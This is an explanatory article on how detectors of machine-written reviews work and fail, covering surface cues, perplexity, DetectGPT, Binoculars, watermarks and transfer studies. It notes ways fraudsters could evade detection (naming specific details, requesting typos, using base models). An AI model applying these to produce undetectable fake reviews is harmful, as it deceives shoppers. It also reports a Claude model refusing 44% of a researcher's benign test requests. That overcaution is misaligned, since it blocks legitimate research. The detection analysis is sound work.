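Actual classifiers often rely on cues about as shallow as a stock phrase. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers split a network's internal signals into features and looked at which ones predicted machine text. The most predictive features often responded to only one or two tokens, or to punctuation and formatting. In academic peer reviews, signs of a human author included sentences starting with "I" or another first-person pronoun, and hedges such as "seems".

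Formatting alone can be enough for a classifier to identify machine-generated text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using only the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and em dashes reached an AUC between 0.943 and 0.997 on three sets of scientific text from existing benchmarks. Standardising the text lowered the macro-F1 of a classifier using a fuller set of 27 surface features by 0.20 to 0.27.

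Some of these differences come from how the researchers gathered the text, and others from how the models actually write. The sparse-autoencoder study argues that it isn't clear which cues should count as illegitimate, since formatting can help detectors that perform almost perfectly. A cue is useful to a shop only if it survives posting. If the review form strips line breaks and straightens quotation marks, a classifier that depends on them can no longer use them, even to detect text from the model it was trained on.

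Other cues concern content. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) examined two classifiers, one built on RoBERTa and one on a smaller relative of BERT. For the RoBERTa classifier, calls to action were a strong sign of machine text, which fits the helpful manner that instruction tuning produces. Invented names made text look human-written. Both classifiers labelled a machine-written news story that mentioned a "Mesa County Courthouse" and a named judge as human, with near-total certainty. A fraudster could presumably exploit this by asking a language model for a review that names a hotel receptionist, a street and a date.

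It can be hard to tell whether a cue indicates a human or a language model. Anshuman and colleagues found that superlatives such as "amazing" and runs of exclamation marks mattered a great deal in their system, but they mention "!!!" in one place as a sign of a human author and in another as something that language models overuse. A ranking of important features shows only that a cue was useful, not which kind of author it indicated, and that may depend on the dataset. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that the most influential features differed markedly from one dataset to another.

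### Machine text as a stand-in for fakes

Many of the first classifiers for machine-written reviews came from researchers trying to detect fake reviews in general. It is rarely possible to prove that a review on a real site is fake, so some researchers commissioned fakes to get labeled data. For *Decoding deception in the online marketplace*, Salminen, Mustak and colleagues (2025) had 307 people in the United Kingdom write 3,070 reviews, half of them about brands that did not exist. Their survey of earlier work includes a well-known 2011 classifier that reached 89.8% accuracy on hotel reviews by paid crowd workers, and a 2013 study in which classifiers trained on crowd workers' fakes transferred poorly to real commercial fakes.

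Salminen's team generated the fake reviews in its 2022 collection with the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, after training it further on Amazon reviews. Thorat and Caines report that the team's RoBERTa classifier was 96% accurate, against 55% for human judges. The training and test reviews came from the same collection, so the fakes in both were written by the same model and prompted in the same way. The 96% therefore measures how well RoBERTa recognises text from that one version of GPT-2.

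In the 2025 survey, Salminen and colleagues add that the classifiers in the earlier study also beat people at spotting human-written fakes. But people were right just 55% of the time on machine-written reviews, so beating them is a low bar and doesn't show that machine text is a good substitute for human-written fakes.

Liu and Poesio (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains*, tested the substitution more directly. They gave a language model the first and last sentences of existing reviews and had it write the middle. They added the resulting reviews to the training data of a RoBERTa classifier meant to find reviews that Yelp's filter had rejected. The Yelp data dates from 2015 or earlier, so people presumably wrote nearly all of it.

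| Training data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews only | 73% | 62% | 46% |
| Plus generated reviews, all labelled fake | 69% | 91% | 5% |
| Plus generated reviews, labelled like the reviews they came from | 79% | 73% | 51% |

When every generated review was labelled fake, the classifier missed nearly all of the fakes it had found before. It probably learned to recognise machine writing, the easiest way to identify most of the labelled fakes, and then accepted almost everything a person had written as genuine. The same change cut recall on Chinese restaurant reviews from 43% to 5%.

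Generated text did help when each review kept the label of its source. Liu and Poesio seem to have trained the generator on the full datasets, including the test reviews, so some of that gain may come from leakage. They also had to rely on Yelp's filter for the labels, and it makes mistakes. Neither weakness would easily explain a fall in recall from 46% to 5%.

### Scores on familiar generators

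Later studies have used newer generators and more elaborate classifiers, but they usually still train and test on text from the same generator. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* calls this setup a "best-case scenario", and most of the high scores for detecting AI-written reviews come from it.

For *A dual-phase framework for detecting authentic and computer-generated customer reviews*, Nawara and Kashef (2025) started with more than 20 million real reviews from sites such as Amazon, TripAdvisor and Yelp, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's article on the project, *Using AI to catch AI* (2025). They used these to identify how people write, had generative AI produce imitations of the reviews, and mixed the real and fake ones. Their two best models caught more than 97% of the machine-written reviews.

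The 20 million human-written reviews provide a broader sample of human writing, which may well reduce false alarms, but they add no information about generators outside the study. The training and test data drew on the same pool of generated reviews, so they shared a generator and prompts. The 97% figure is also recall, not precision.

The system also uses timing and metadata, such as whether many reviews arrived within a short period or from one internet address, and whether the reviewer bought the product. These signals could make it more useful on a real platform because a new language model doesn't change them. But a generated review has no purchase record or internet address, so researchers testing these signals on generated text have to invent them, and a classifier can then learn to recognize the invented data. Metadata from real fraud would make the test more convincing.

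Nawara and Kashef also treat flawless spelling and grammar as a major warning sign. Most current chatbots probably write this way, so the cue may carry over to new ones better than a phrase that one chatbot overuses. But it would also flag honest reviews that buyers translated with a chatbot, and a fraudster can remove it by asking for a few typing errors.

Liu and Poesio tried to make the training problem harder in a second paper, *Exploring the Usage of Knowledge Graphs* (2025). Small language models contain little information about particular products, so their reviews are vague and easy to spot. A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them, here books, keywords and summaries of readers' reviews. Liu and Poesio gave this information to a version of Llama 3.1, either in the prompt or by merging it into the model's input layer, and had it write book reviews. The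 detector combined measures of predictability with two fine-tuned language models, Falcon and Mistral.

| Generated reviews | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge graph | 88.5% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Knowledge graph in the prompt | 88.8% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Knowledge graph in the input layer | 89.8% | 87.9% | 91.8% |

Only the second gain, 1.3 percentage points, was statistically significant. Its meaning depends on whether the knowledge-graph reviews were used for training, and the paper contradicts itself on this. The abstract describes them as training data, in which case the more informed reviews made the detector slightly better. According to the description of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the detector on the original reviews and Llama paraphrases of them, and used the knowledge-graph reviews only for testing. In that case, the prompts differed between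 training and test, and the higher recall means that the supposedly more realistic reviews were easier to catch than the paraphrases.

Under both readings, Llama models wrote all the machine text. The experiment can therefore show whether extra product knowledge makes Llama reviews harder for a detector trained on Llama text to catch, but not how well that detector would catch fake reviews written with other models.

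## Predictability scores and watermarks

Trained classifiers learn from sample text. Detectors that use a scoring model need no samples, so they are called zero-shot. Watermark tests need no samples either.

### Perplexity

The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log probabilities that the scoring model gives to its tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77, so the log-likelihood of the two words is ln 0.44 + ln 0.77 = −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08. Dividing by the number of tokens and dropping the minus sign gives the log-perplexity, 0.54. The perplexity is e^0.54, or about 1.7, which is equivalent to a choice between about 1.7 equally likely tokens each time.

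Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text. A language model mostly generates tokens that it assigns high probability, and other models trained on similar data tend to assign those tokens high probability too. The simplest zero-shot detector therefore flags any review whose perplexity falls below a threshold.

Perplexity scoring still works on some chatbots. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used small models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families to score answers by ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, paired with human answers of similar length. The AUC was about 0.91 once they treated low perplexity as the sign of machine text. But both generators date from 2023 or earlier, and no detector in the benchmark stayed reliable when both the language model and the domain were new.

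Perplexity also depends on the prompt, which the detector never sees. If a seller asks a chatbot to review a titanium kettle with a bamboo handle, "bamboo" is a likely word for a model given the request but an unlikely one for a scoring model given only the review, so the review looks more human than it should. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem, after a passage that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Their scoring model gave the passage a higher perplexity than the average for human text. The opposite error, mistaking a human review for an AI-written one, is probably common, because many honest customers write predictable phrases such as "Great product, fast delivery, would buy again".

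### DetectGPT

Comparing a text with slightly altered copies of itself can reduce the problem. In Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, the statistic is

*d* = ln *p*(*x*) − average of ln *p*(*x̃*)

where *p* is the scoring model's probability, *x* is the text and each *x̃* is an altered copy. To make a copy, a second model, T5, fills in blanks that replace random two-word stretches until about 15% of the words have changed. The method makes 100 copies and divides *d* by the standard deviation of their log-probabilities.

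The idea is that a model's own text is near a local peak of the probability that the model assigns to text. The model picked the words because they were likely, so most replacements make the text less likely. A person picked words for other reasons, so a replacement is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. Suppose a machine-written review has a log-probability of −100, and copies with some words replaced average −112 with a standard deviation of 4. Its score is 12/4 = 3. A human-written review with a log-probability of −150, whose copies average −151 with the same standard deviation, has a score of 0.25. An unusual subject affects the score less because the score depends on how much the changes lower the probability.

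When the same model generated and scored the text, DetectGPT's average AUC over five open models was 0.97 on news articles, 0.92 on Wikipedia passages and 0.97 on stories. The corresponding averages for raw log-probability were 0.83, 0.82 and 0.95.

A shopping site's detector can rarely score a review with the model that wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT with every pairing of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J as generator and scoring model, and it did best when the two were the same. With GPT-J as the scoring model, according to *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models*, the AUC was 0.92 on GPT-J's own text but 0.6 on GPT-2's, not far above chance. GPT-J was also a worse scoring model on average than the other two. These models are now mainly of historical interest, but the result shows that the performance of a method with no training data can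 still depend on which model generated the text.

### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT is slow because it has to score a hundred copies of each text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the copies with a comparison at each position in the original text, between the token that is there and the tokens the model might have picked instead. On five sets of news articles this cut the running time from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. The score is

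(ln *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the log-probability the text would have on average if the model redrew every token, keeping the earlier words fixed, and *σ* is the standard deviation of that log-probability.

Jurafsky and Martin's four probabilities for the word after "so long and thanks for" (0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08) add up to 1, so they make a complete example. The average log-probability is 0.44 × ln 0.44 + 0.33 × ln 0.33 + 0.15 × ln 0.15 + 0.08 × ln 0.08 = −1.21, and the standard deviation is 0.53. If the writer chose "all", the score for this position is (−0.82 + 1.21) / 0.53, or about 0.7. If the writer chose "that", it is (−2.53 + 1.21) / 0.53, or about −2.5. For a whole text, the detector adds up the differences between each word's log-probability and the average at its position, then divides by the square root of the summed variances.

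By this formula, a text that the scoring model wrote by sampling tokens directly from its own probabilities would score 0 on average. A clearly positive score means the writer kept to likely words more closely than that. Bao and colleagues found scores of around 3 for machine text and near 0 for human text, so their generators probably favoured likely words more than such sampling would.

The table gives the AUC for five open models, averaged over news, Wikipedia passages and stories. In the columns headed "GPT-Neo scores", GPT-Neo scores all the text, whichever model wrote it, just as a platform with one detector would use the same scoring model throughout.

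| Generator | DetectGPT, generator scores | DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scores | Fast-DetectGPT, generator scores | Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-Neo scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.992 | 0.852 | 0.997 | 0.983 |
| OPT-2.7 | 0.976 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 0.957 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| GPT-J | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| GPT-NeoX | 0.894 | 0.840 | 0.975 | 0.940 |

Fast-DetectGPT's performance drops much less than DetectGPT's when the scoring model is not the generator. The averages that Bao and colleagues report for an unknown generator are slightly too high because they include text from GPT-Neo, which was also the scoring model. Excluding that text lowers the average AUC from 0.968 to 0.960 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.874 to 0.847 for DetectGPT. The choice of scoring model also matters a lot. On GPT-2's text, DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.85 with GPT-Neo as the scoring model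 and about 0.6 with GPT-J.

The developers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 didn't let outsiders score arbitrary text with them, so Bao and colleagues used GPT-J to redraw the tokens and GPT-Neo to score them. The AUC was 0.96 on ChatGPT's text and 0.91 on GPT-4's. DetectGPT reached 0.82 and 0.62, below plain log-likelihood's 0.94 and 0.82, although it had beaten log-likelihood on the open models. A RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's text reached 0.75 and 0.57.

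A detector with a high AUC can still wrongly flag many human-written texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories while flagging 1% of the human ones, but to catch 89% of GPT-4's, it had to flag nearly 10% of the human ones. That rate would be far too high on a platform where most reviews are honest.

### Binoculars

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it uses two closely related models:

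*B* = log-perplexity of the text / log-cross-perplexity

The log-cross-perplexity estimates how unpredictable the text would be if a machine had written it. It is the average surprise of one model at the other's predictions for each position. If both models gave the four probabilities above, it would be 1.21 at that position. The ratio would be 0.82/1.21, or about 0.7, for "all" and 2.53/1.21, or about 2.1, for "that". Low scores indicate machine-written text.

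An odd subject raises both the numerator and the denominator of the Binoculars score, so it has less effect on the ratio. The passage about an astrophysicist capybara scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it as AI-written. Using two versions of the open model Falcon, one of them instruction-tuned, Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and student essays at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without being trained on any ChatGPT text.

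The result is impressive, but Binoculars still depends on the generator. The method assumes that its two scoring models resemble each other and the generator more than they resemble a person. Hans and colleagues describe the score as indicating how likely it is that a similar language model could have written the text. As chatbots change, a pair of models from 2023 may resemble them less. A platform could switch to a newer pair, but without labelled fakes it would have trouble telling whether the switch had helped.

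*DNA-DetectLLM*, a 2025 successor, keeps Binoculars' denominator but changes the numerator. According to *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026), it replaces each token with the most likely one under the scoring model, then averages the surprise of this repaired text with that of the original. In the four-word example, "that" would score (2.53 + 0.82) / (2 × 1.21), or about 1.4, and "all" would stay at 0.7. The closer a text is to its repaired version, the more it looks machine-written.

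All these scores need a threshold, so "zero-shot" is a slight exaggeration. As with a trained classifier, a platform would have to set the threshold on human reviews like its own, because stock phrases are common in reviews and a threshold that suits news may flag too many human reviews. Buyers writing in a second language might also be wrongly flagged, since they may use simpler and more predictable wording. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of English essays by non-native speakers, and Bao and colleagues warn that their own method may share the bias.

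Another zero-shot approach is to ask a chatbot whether a machine wrote the text. Baidya and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini reached an AUC of 0.909 on answers by Mistral-7B, and that the best open model they tried reached 0.898. Thresholding perplexity with a tiny model works about as well and is much cheaper to run. The chatbot's verdict may also depend on how closely it is related to the generator.

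### Why short reviews are hard

A single token is weak evidence, so all these scores need many tokens. Suppose the log-probability of a token has a standard deviation of 2.5 and that machine text is more predictable by 0.4 per token on average. Averaging over *T* tokens leaves the gap at 0.4 but shrinks the standard deviation to 2.5/√*T*. If the averages are normally distributed, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(0.4 × √*T* / (2.5 × √2))

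where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The last column of the table shows the recall if the platform accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

| Tokens | Standard deviation of the average | AUC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 250 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.9998 | 99.7% |

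The fake reviews that Liu and colleagues generated averaged 55 to 60 words, or roughly 75 tokens. In this illustration, a detector that is nearly perfect on a long article misses five out of six reviews of that length. The gap and the standard deviation are assumptions, but whatever their values, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many tokens.

Real texts depart from the formula partly because some people and some products produce more predictable reviews than others, and extra tokens don't average out that variation. Bao and colleagues cut stories to different lengths and found that Fast-DetectGPT improved steadily with length, while DetectGPT's accuracy on GPT-4's stories rose and then fell beyond 90 words. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars also did better with more tokens.

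Scoring several reviews from the same account together provides more tokens. Ten reviews of 30 tokens each would give an AUC of about 0.975 under the same assumptions, if the same writer, human or machine, produced all ten. The average would be less informative for an account that mixes copied, human and generated reviews.

### How a watermark works

Unlike the differences that predictability scores look for, a watermark is added to text on purpose. In the best-known scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list before it picks each token. It then adds a constant, δ, to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^δ. The split changes from one position to the next, so no word is always green.

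If "all" and "that" are green in the four-word example and "the" and "your" are red, the chance of a green word without a watermark is 0.44 + 0.08 = 0.52, or 52%. With δ = 1, the watermark multiplies the green words' weights by about 2.7, which raises that chance to about 75%. If one word had a probability of 99%, the watermark would barely change the choice. The watermark therefore depends on places where several words would fit, and these are more common in an opinion about a kettle than in a list of its dimensions.

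The detector needs the key but not the language model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens *g* among the *T* tokens of the text, and computes

*z* = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*T*)

where *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the standard deviation of that number. With *γ* = 0.5, 28 green tokens out of 40 give *z* = (28 − 20) / √10, or about 2.5. The same share of green in a longer text, 140 out of 200, gives *z* = (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7.

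Under the rule *z* > 4, the detector wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The 200-token text easily exceeds that threshold, but the 40-token text does not. If 70% of the tokens in marked text are green, *z* averages 0.4 × √*T*, so it reaches 4 at about 100 tokens.

Watermarks still work much better than predictability scores on short reviews. Among watermarked reviews of 75 tokens, with an expected 70% of the tokens green, a threshold of *z* > 4 would catch about three in ten. A platform that could accept a 1% false positive rate could lower the threshold to about 2.3 and catch about nine in ten, compared with 17% for the predictability score in the table.

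A watermark test requires the right key. *BiMark* (2025) notes that about a share *γ* of the tokens in unmarked text will be green, so *z* averages 0. The same is true of text from a person, an unmarked language model or a model whose developer uses a different key. A test for one developer's key therefore catches other developers' text only by chance, which makes it the clearest case of evidence tied to one generator.

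The SynthID-Text method, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, does not favour a fixed list of tokens. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, describes it as a knockout tournament between candidate tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. In each round, every candidate gets a 0 or a 1, determined by a secret key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are broken at random. If one token is nearly certain, nearly all the candidates are the same and the tournament has little effect. The detector averages the 0s and 1s over the text, which gives about 1/2 for unmarked text and more for marked text. Averaged over possible keys, the method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, provided it doesn't mark the same context twice.

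### Who marks text and who can check

Text watermarks became much more common in 2026. Since 2 August, the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft, had signed a voluntary code on how to do so by that date, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Organisations that signed the code may not yet mark the text from all their models.

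Anthropic's Claude models watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Its support page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including several from before the law took effect. Six of the older models may not apply the watermark under some settings.

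OpenAI calls its watermarking system textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company began watermarking text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026 for eligible users in the EU, and that API customers worldwide can opt in. A seller who uses ChatGPT in the United States may therefore produce reviews with no watermark. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, described a rollout over several weeks and noted that detection is harder for short texts.

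Google had watermarked text on a large scale before either company. In a test of SynthID-Text, it gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those of users who got unwatermarked answers.

Review sites mostly can't check for these marks. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to bodies such as regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, and to selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. A shop screening customer reviews doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, though Anthropic plans to widen access. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes detector access that starts with researchers, and the public checking tool in OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent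 AI ecosystem* (2026) is for images and audio. Google announced in *SynthID Detector* that its portal would accept text from early testers, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome only for images, video and audio.

Even a platform with access to every company's detector would have to run each one separately. If it allowed 1% false positives on each of ten independent tests, it would wrongly flag about 10% of human reviews, so it would need a stricter threshold for each test. Stricter thresholds would reduce detection most for short reviews.

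Outsiders can't easily replace the official detectors. Desyatirikov tested whether Claude models carry a watermark, without having the key, by asking them to write out long numbers and then choose one of four fruits. If a model has this kind of watermark, changing the last digit of the number should shift its choice of fruit in the same direction regardless of how the sentence starts. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a large shift, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had not yet marked, showed almost none. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the numbers, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand.

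By November, Anthropic had listed the other two models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, as watermarked. Sonnet 5 now showed a shift almost as large as Fable's and in a similar pattern, which is good evidence that the watermark caused it. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost nothing. An unmarked open model had also produced a shift as large as Fable's. The test takes thousands of requests to a model and can't determine whether a particular review carries a watermark.

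Rewriting a text can weaken both watermarks and predictability scores. Anthropic points out that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, while light proofreading may leave too little of it to detect. A platform that deleted every watermarked review would therefore remove honest translated ones and leave up fakes from models that don't watermark their text.

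## Tests on language models, prompts and products the detector has not seen

Studies that separate the effect of a new language model from the effects of new prompts, subjects, text lengths and human writing suggest that switching from one chatbot to another often reduces a detector's performance only slightly. Switching from chatbots to base models can make the detector nearly useless. Human writing from a new source can be as damaging, because the detector may flag most of the honest writers.

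### Changing one thing at a time

Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, built a collection of texts to test the causes separately. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: abstracts of scientific papers, news articles, answers to questions, and Amazon reviews of at least 350 characters. Seven language models then wrote a counterpart to each text using each of six prompting methods, producing 504,000 machine texts. The simplest method gave the model only the product, the rating and a target length. Another showed the model three human texts to imitate, and a third had the model criticise and revise its own draft for up to three rounds.

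The researchers trained a separate detector for each of the 168 combinations of language model, prompt and domain, once with a multilingual version of RoBERTa and once with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Each detector classified texts that differed from its training data in only one respect. Half of the test texts were written by humans, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

When the prompt, language model and domain were the same in training and testing, accuracy was close to perfect on average, and between about 94% and 100% on reviews. Changing the prompt had little effect unless the three-example prompt was involved, which lowered average accuracy to between 80% and 89%. Changing the model did the most harm to detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar, which did poorly on text from Llama. Transfer among the other models was more stable. Changing the domain caused the largest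 losses. Detectors trained on abstracts were only 57% accurate on news articles, although the same language model had written the machine text in both. Detectors trained on reviews or question answers did better on news.

In the prompt and model tests, the human half of the test set stays the same, so the false positive rate can't change and all the lost accuracy comes from missed machine text. If a detector clears nearly all the human texts, 80% accuracy means that it catches only about 60% of the machine texts, and 89% means that it catches about 78%. In the domain test the human texts also change, so the 57% accuracy could come from missing machine-written news, flagging human-written news, or both.

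Some of the accuracy lost with the three-example prompt comes from the text being harder to detect, rather than from a failure of transfer. When Llama wrote news articles from three examples, detectors trained on that kind of text were only 78% or 79% accurate, against at least 99% when it wrote from the bare prompt. Imitating the examples had made Llama's articles more like human ones. It didn't have this effect on Llama's reviews, where the matching detectors were still 98% or 99% accurate.

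To find out why some transfers fail, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of style, such as the share of words that are past-tense verbs. If people use the past tense more than model A does but no more than model B does, a detector that learned this cue from A may miss text from B. For each feature, the researchers subtracted the gap between human and machine text in the test data from the gap in the training data, then correlated the result with accuracy. The table gives the strongest feature for each kind of change.

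| What changed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.11 (passive voice) | 0.12 (present tense) |
| Model | 0.42 (past tense) | 0.39 (the pronoun "it") |
| Domain | 0.30 (passive voice) | 0.29 (passive voice) |

These correlations are weak to moderate, and none of the domain ones remained significant after correction for the number of features tested. When the prompt changed, the best feature had a stronger correlation for reviews (0.44 with DeBERTa and 0.49 with RoBERTa) than for the other domains (0.16 to 0.26). For reviews written by Llama, the number of short sentences had a correlation of about 0.75 with accuracy. With 36 pairs of training and test prompts and 80 features, the best feature would reach roughly 0.4 by chance. The Llama result is therefore probably real, but many of the smaller correlations for single models may not be.

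The method may also understate how much style matters. The shift from A to B is the shift from B to A with the sign reversed. If detectors transfer equally badly in both directions, the two cases cancel out and the correlation is zero, however different the styles are. The correlations therefore mainly show which direction of transfer is harder.

### Per-model scores near 50%

Schäfer and colleagues' paper has some of the best evidence on generators, but its breakdown of the results needs careful interpretation. Their detector had an F1 of 99.98% on held-out Google reviews. Its scores by source were 50.00% on human reviews, 49.97% on Gemini's and 100% on those from each of the other five models. They conclude that the detector has problems with human and Gemini reviews, but a detector that got half of the human reviews wrong couldn't score 99.98% overall.

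Every score in these lists is either exactly 100% or no higher than 50%, as one would expect if macro-F1 was computed separately on each author's texts. For example, if the detector catches 999 of 1,000 reviews by Gemini, its recall *r* is 0.999 and its precision is 1, because the group contains no human reviews to flag wrongly. F1 for the machine class is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.9995. The one missed review counts as a prediction of "human", so the software also computes an F1 for the human class, which is 0 because the group has no human reviews. The average of the two is about 0.4998. If the detector had caught all 1,000, there would be only one class to average, and the score would be 1.

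In general, a score *m* of at most 0.5 corresponds to

*m* = *r* / (1 + *r*), and therefore *r* = *m* / (1 − *m*)

This reading is an inference from the numbers, but it is consistent with the F1 that Schäfer and colleagues report. On short Google reviews by three unseen models, it implies that the detector caught 99.6% of Phi-4's reviews, 99.5% of Grok 4's and 97.2% of Qwen3's, and correctly classified 99.96% of the human ones. With equal numbers of human and machine reviews, that gives 99.4% overall, the same as the reported F1.

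The other check uses RAID, the benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews on which the detector's F1 fell to between 30% and 41%. RAID contains text from 11 language models. If it has 34 machine texts for each human one, four from each open model and two from each proprietary one, the converted figures match all three overall scores to within 0.2 percentage points. The table assumes this mix and shows the share of each model's texts that the detector caught.

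| Author | Film reviews | News | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 100% | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 72% |
| Mistral, chat version | 99.8% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama, chat version | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| MPT, chat version | 91% | 63% | 51% |
| Cohere, chat version | 64% | 28% | 20% |
| Cohere | 33% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-3 | 24% | 12% | 12% |
| Mistral, base version | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 5% | 8% | 6% |
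| MPT, base version | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| People (wrongly flagged) | 12% | 10% | 4% |

Schäfer and colleagues thought the domain mattered more than the language model, partly because the detector seemed not to detect Mistral's text, although its training data included reviews by an instruction-tuned Mistral model. On the one-class reading, the detector caught nearly all the film reviews by Mistral's chat version and almost none by its base version. Both sets covered the same subject and were compared with the same human reviews, but the two versions probably received different prompts, because a base model only continues text.

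Detection also depends on the domain. For the chat version of Mistral, the detector caught 99.8% of film reviews but 55% of Reddit posts. The gap between the two versions of Mistral on film reviews was larger. All six models behind the training data were chatbots, and the detector seems to have learned what chatbot writing looks like.

The detector's 41% macro-F1 on film reviews is also low partly because RAID contains far more machine-written reviews than human ones. It missed about 45% of the machine-written reviews, and these missed reviews outnumber the human reviews it labelled correctly by about 17 to 1. This lowers F1 for the human class to 10%. With equal numbers of human and machine-written reviews, the same detector would have a macro-F1 of about 71%.

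The film reviews are the part of RAID most like what a shop would see. They differed from the training data in subject and presumably in prompts, and the detector still caught at least 99% of those written by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the chat versions of Llama and Mistral. It also wrongly flagged 12% of the human reviews. A fraudster doesn't have to use a chatbot, since anyone with a suitable computer can download a base model, give it a few genuine reviews and have it continue with another.

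### From one chatbot to another

Other studies disagree about how much performance detectors lose on unseen chatbots. Baidya and colleagues trained RoBERTa to recognise ChatGPT's answers to questions, then tested it on answers by five small, open, instruction-tuned models. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* trained simple classifiers on 30 hand-defined features, using data from either the PAN or the COLING contest, and tested them on 761 texts by GPT-5.2, 1,049 by DeepSeek V3.2 and 228 by Gemini 3 Pro.

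*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) detects AI-written peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers. It splits a review into separate claims and compares them with the claims in AI-written reviews of the same paper, because language models tend to raise the same points while people raise more varied ones. It combines this comparison with measures of predictability and sorts reviews into three classes: written by a person, written by a person and polished by a language model, or written entirely by a model. The training reviews came from two versions of Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3. The unseen models, given the same prompts, were Mistral Large 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model gpt-oss-120b.

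| Detector | Share caught, familiar models | Share caught, unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues, reviews of 100 to 300 words | 99.9% or more | 99.8% or more (Phi-4, Grok 4, Qwen3) |
| *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained on PAN | 98.0% | GPT-5.2 76.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 99.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 99.6% |
| *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained on COLING | 97.8% | GPT-5.2 96.6%, DeepSeek V3.2 96.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 81.6% |
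| Duarte and colleagues | 91% | 67% |
| Baidya and colleagues, RoBERTa | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.976 to 0.993 |

The figures for Schäfer and colleagues in this table rest on the one-class reading.

The classifiers trained on the two contest datasets, PAN and COLING, examined the same texts. The PAN classifier had difficulty detecting GPT-5.2 but detected Gemini 3 Pro easily, and the COLING classifier had the opposite result. How well a detector does therefore depends on the combination of its training data and the generator, so a platform can't infer from one detector's failure on a new chatbot whether another detector will fail too. Some of the variation may come from differences in subject or length, if the three sets of texts differed in those ways.

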